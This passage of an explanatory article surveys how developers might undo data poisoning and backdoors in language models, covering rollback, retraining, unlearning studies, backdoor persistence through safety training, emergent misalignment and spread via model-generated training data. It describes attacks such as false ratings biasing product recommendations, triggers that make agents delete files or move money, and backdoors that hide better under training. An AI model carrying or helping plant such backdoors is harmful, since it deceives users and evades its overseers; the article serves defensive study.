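| Further training to correct the behaviour | Good examples, and preferably the trigger | Usually a short training run | The fault remains where the new examples don't reach it |

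### Rollback

A developer can roll back quickly if it knows which update caused the fault, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o in about a day. When a model updates more often, the bad update may be many versions back. With a new checkpoint every five hours, poison that entered the model ten days ago is 48 versions back.

Keeping that many versions is feasible. At one byte per weight, a copy of a model as large as Kimi K2.5 takes up about a terabyte. To find the first bad version, the developer can test the middle one, rule out half the versions, and repeat with the rest. Six tests are enough for 48 versions.

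This search works only if the developer can reproduce the fault and a single update introduced it. An attacker who submits a few ratings a day might raise the chance of a boot recommendation from 5% to 30% over 48 updates, or about half a percentage point each time. No version then stands out as the first bad one, and the developer has to decide how much bias to accept.

Going back ten days also throws away ten days of legitimate improvement. The developer still has the logs, but they contain reactions to versions it has withdrawn, and training like Cursor's works best with feedback on the current version. Retraining on the logs would also bring back the poison unless somebody removed it first.

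Rollback can't repair what the model has already written. If a poisoned coding assistant has put security holes in people's programs, the holes will stay there until somebody finds and fixes them.

### Retraining without the bad data

Retraining removes the poison completely if the developer has found all of it. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) points out that poisoned examples left in the data can put the same backdoor into the new model.

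Removing most of the poison may not be enough. Suppose it takes 250 false ratings to promote the boots, and the attacker submitted 1,000. If a developer finds and deletes 700, the remaining 300 can still make the attack succeed.

How much training the developer has to repeat depends on when the poison arrived. If it was in the text the model first learned from, the developer has to repeat all the training. Poisoned ratings usually come later, so the developer can go back to the last clean checkpoint and repeat only the updates after it. This combines rollback with retraining, and the developer needs to know when the first bad update happened and which examples were bad.

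An attacker can also try to make deletion take longer. *Hard to Forget* (2021) describes users who supply carefully chosen data and then ask the company to erase it. Their data slows some of the methods companies might use to avoid full retraining.

### Shortcuts that leave poison behind

Researchers have proposed many shortcuts. A developer can continue training on the good data alone, or reverse the training step on the bad examples so the weights move the other way. Other methods retrain only the model's last few layers or weaken the weights that matter most for the bad examples.

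In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight unlearning methods under generous conditions. They gave each method a complete list of the poisoned examples and up to 10% of the computation used in the original training. They used two models, an image classifier and a version of GPT-2 with 355 million weights that judged whether film reviews were positive. No method removed every kind of poison as well as retraining did.

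Some kinds of poisoning were easier to remove than others. In one test, an attack aimed to make an image classifier worse at everything, and poisoning 2.5% of the images cut its accuracy to 70%. Further training on the good images raised accuracy to 87%, close to the 89% of a retrained model, while reversing the training step left the classifier no better than guessing. Further training usually failed when the attack affected only particular inputs.

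Most of the methods looked successful on a common privacy test, which checks whether a model still predicts the deleted examples unusually well, as models often do with examples from their training. Pawelczyk and colleagues devised a more sensitive test. They added random noise to some training examples, later looked for signs of that noise in the model, and found that the deleted examples still influenced it.

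Researchers have suggested two reasons why a poisoned update is hard to undo. Poisoned examples seem to move a model's weights further than the same number of ordinary examples, so undoing their effect takes more training. They also seem to move the weights in directions that ordinary examples hardly affect. For example, if a model has two weights and ordinary examples change only the first, training on more of them will never correct a change that poison made to the second. The evidence for both explanations comes from simpler models than GPT-2, so it is uncertain how well they apply to language models.

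*MUBox* (2025) also found that how well unlearning worked in an image classifier varied greatly with the type of attack. When the number of false labels doubled from 2,500 to 5,000, one method could no longer remove them without making the classifier less accurate.

### Poison that survives later training

Developers often train a model further for other reasons, and this might remove poison they don't know about, but early evidence was discouraging. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in language models and then applied standard safety training. The backdoors could survive it, according to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025). Training against the bad behaviour sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, which made the backdoors harder to find.

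Hubinger and colleagues had planted the backdoors by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) instead poisoned 0.1% of the 100 billion tokens of text that their models first learned from. The models had between 604 million and 7 billion weights. The researchers then used example replies and DPO to make the models helpful and safe.

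Three of the four attacks still had a measurable effect. One made the models write gibberish when a trigger appeared, in some cases for every prompt that contained it. This backdoor survived even with only 0.001% of the text poisoned. Another made the models repeat text that was supposed to stay private.

The third attack had no trigger. It made the models favour one product over another, such as HP printers over Epson printers, or a false statement over a true one. This is close to what the boot maker wants, but Zhang and colleagues measured only which of two answers the model gave a higher probability. In earlier experiments, poisoned models often gave the attacker's answer a higher probability without writing it.

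The fourth attack was supposed to make the models comply with harmful requests. It failed because the models never learned the behaviour properly, so its failure is not evidence that later training removes poison.

Training on clean text can still weaken a backdoor. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* tested this on a model with 6.9 billion weights and a backdoor that switched its output from English to German. As the model trained on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, the backdoor slowly became less reliable, at a rate that depended on how the poisoned and clean text had been mixed. One version of the backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps.

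*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports that ordinary backdoors lost 50% to 70% of their effect over several rounds of clean fine-tuning, while a backdoor designed to last kept more than 99%.

An attacker who can keep voting doesn't need such a durable backdoor. Suppose honest feedback removes a tenth of the model's bias towards one maker's boots each day, while new false ratings add one percentage point. The bias grows towards ten points, the level at which honest feedback removes as much as the false ratings add.

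### Reversing broad misbehaviour

Emergent misalignment has been much easier to reverse. A version of GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after training on insecure code. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports that further training on 120 examples of secure code was enough to reduce its misaligned answers to 0%.

Good examples from another subject worked almost as well. Wang and colleagues reported that a similar amount of training on correct health advice left only 0.5% of answers misaligned. The health advice had mainly corrected the general misalignment, and the model was still more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code.

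On a wider set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour had not returned to their original level after 180 training steps. Wang and colleagues warned that their results did not mean light training could fix every kind. Vetter and colleagues found another quick remedy in open models. They adjusted a single internal feature, which brought the rate of misaligned answers close to normal.

Dubiński and colleagues found that a small amount of misalignment can survive much more training. After they trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations, it answered the usual questions almost as well as the original model. But when the prompt asked for a Python string, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate without that instruction.

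That is far below the rates from mixing the two kinds of data in one training set, but a tester who read 100 answers in the Python format would have only about a one-in-three chance of seeing a misaligned one.

### Why hidden faults are harder to correct

Training corrects a model most where it does badly. A broadly malicious model gives bad answers to many questions, so good examples on almost any subject can weaken the shared tendency behind them. A backdoor has little effect unless its trigger appears. The model already handles text without the trigger well, so training on more of that text does little to change the weights responsible for the backdoor.

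A poisoned model uses many of the same weights for text with and without the trigger, which may be why clean training slowly weakens some backdoors. But its behaviour can differ sharply between the two. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports eight tests on models that write by filling in blanks instead of working from left to right. The backdoors worked on 87% to 100% of prompts with the trigger. Without it, the models produced the attacker's output at most 4% of the time in seven of the tests, and 18% of the time in the eighth, because that model was already willing to answer some harmful requests. The paper's removal method uses this difference by training the poisoned model to behave as it does when there is no trigger.

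A developer who knows the trigger can often remove a backdoor quickly. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) studied eight backdoors in models with up to 8 billion weights. Most of the triggers were three unusual words. To remove a backdoor, they inserted its trigger into 1% of a set of ordinary texts, which were otherwise unchanged. Training on this set taught the model to ignore the trigger in only 20 steps. In Llama 3.1 8B, 20 steps on text without triggers left the backdoors intact.

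Removing one backdoor sometimes disabled others. The triggers looked alike, so the models may partly have learned to ignore odd strings of words. In the same Llama model, removing the backdoor that switched the output to German also suppressed the one that switched it to French. But removing backdoors of other types left the one that made the model write "MY NAME IS BOB" almost fully effective.

These results suggest a possible way to remove a backdoor whose trigger is unknown. The developer plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, trains the model to ignore that trigger, and hopes that the first backdoor disappears too. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) reports 115 experiments with this method on an agent with 8 billion weights. The original backdoors made the agent take actions such as deleting files or transferring money when it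 encountered a certain place name, language or internet address.

Planting the second backdoor erased the first in about 56% of the experiments. In some of the others, the original trigger set off the new backdoor's action. After the researchers trained the agent to ignore the new trigger, the original backdoor worked less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 runs. When an agent had several hidden backdoors, planting another erased only about 36% of them, but training the agent to ignore the new trigger again removed most of the rest.

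The treatment is promising, but Huang and colleagues could check the result because they knew the original trigger. A developer facing a real attack would not know whether the model had a backdoor before or after the treatment. The researchers also found traces of an original trigger in one agent's inner layers after its behaviour had returned to normal. It is unclear whether later training could make such a backdoor work again.

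The boot maker's poison has no secret trigger, but it affects only conversations about boots. A developer who knew about it might be able to correct it by training on a small set of balanced boot recommendations, but additional honest ratings of recipes probably wouldn't correct it. No one knows how long a preference planted through ratings would last in a large commercial model.

### Models trained on a poisoned model's output

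A fault can also outlast the model that first had it, because developers use existing models to write training examples and judge replies for new ones. If an attacker had poisoned one of the models that helped produce GPT-6 Astra's training data, rolling that model back would not repair Astra.

Huang and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Boisvert and others that tested this kind of spread in agents. An attacker poisoned the material that a teacher model encountered while producing training data, and a student model trained on that data learned a backdoor that leaked information.

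A fault can reach a new model before anyone understands it, as ChatGPT's harmless habit of mentioning goblins reached GPT-5.5. To repair a poisoned model completely, a developer would need records of every later model that had learned from its output, and would have to test each one.

A poisoned update is even harder to undo once the model's weights are published. Other companies can download the model and build on it, as Cursor did with Kimi K2.5. The original developer can release a corrected version but can't roll back the copies others already have.
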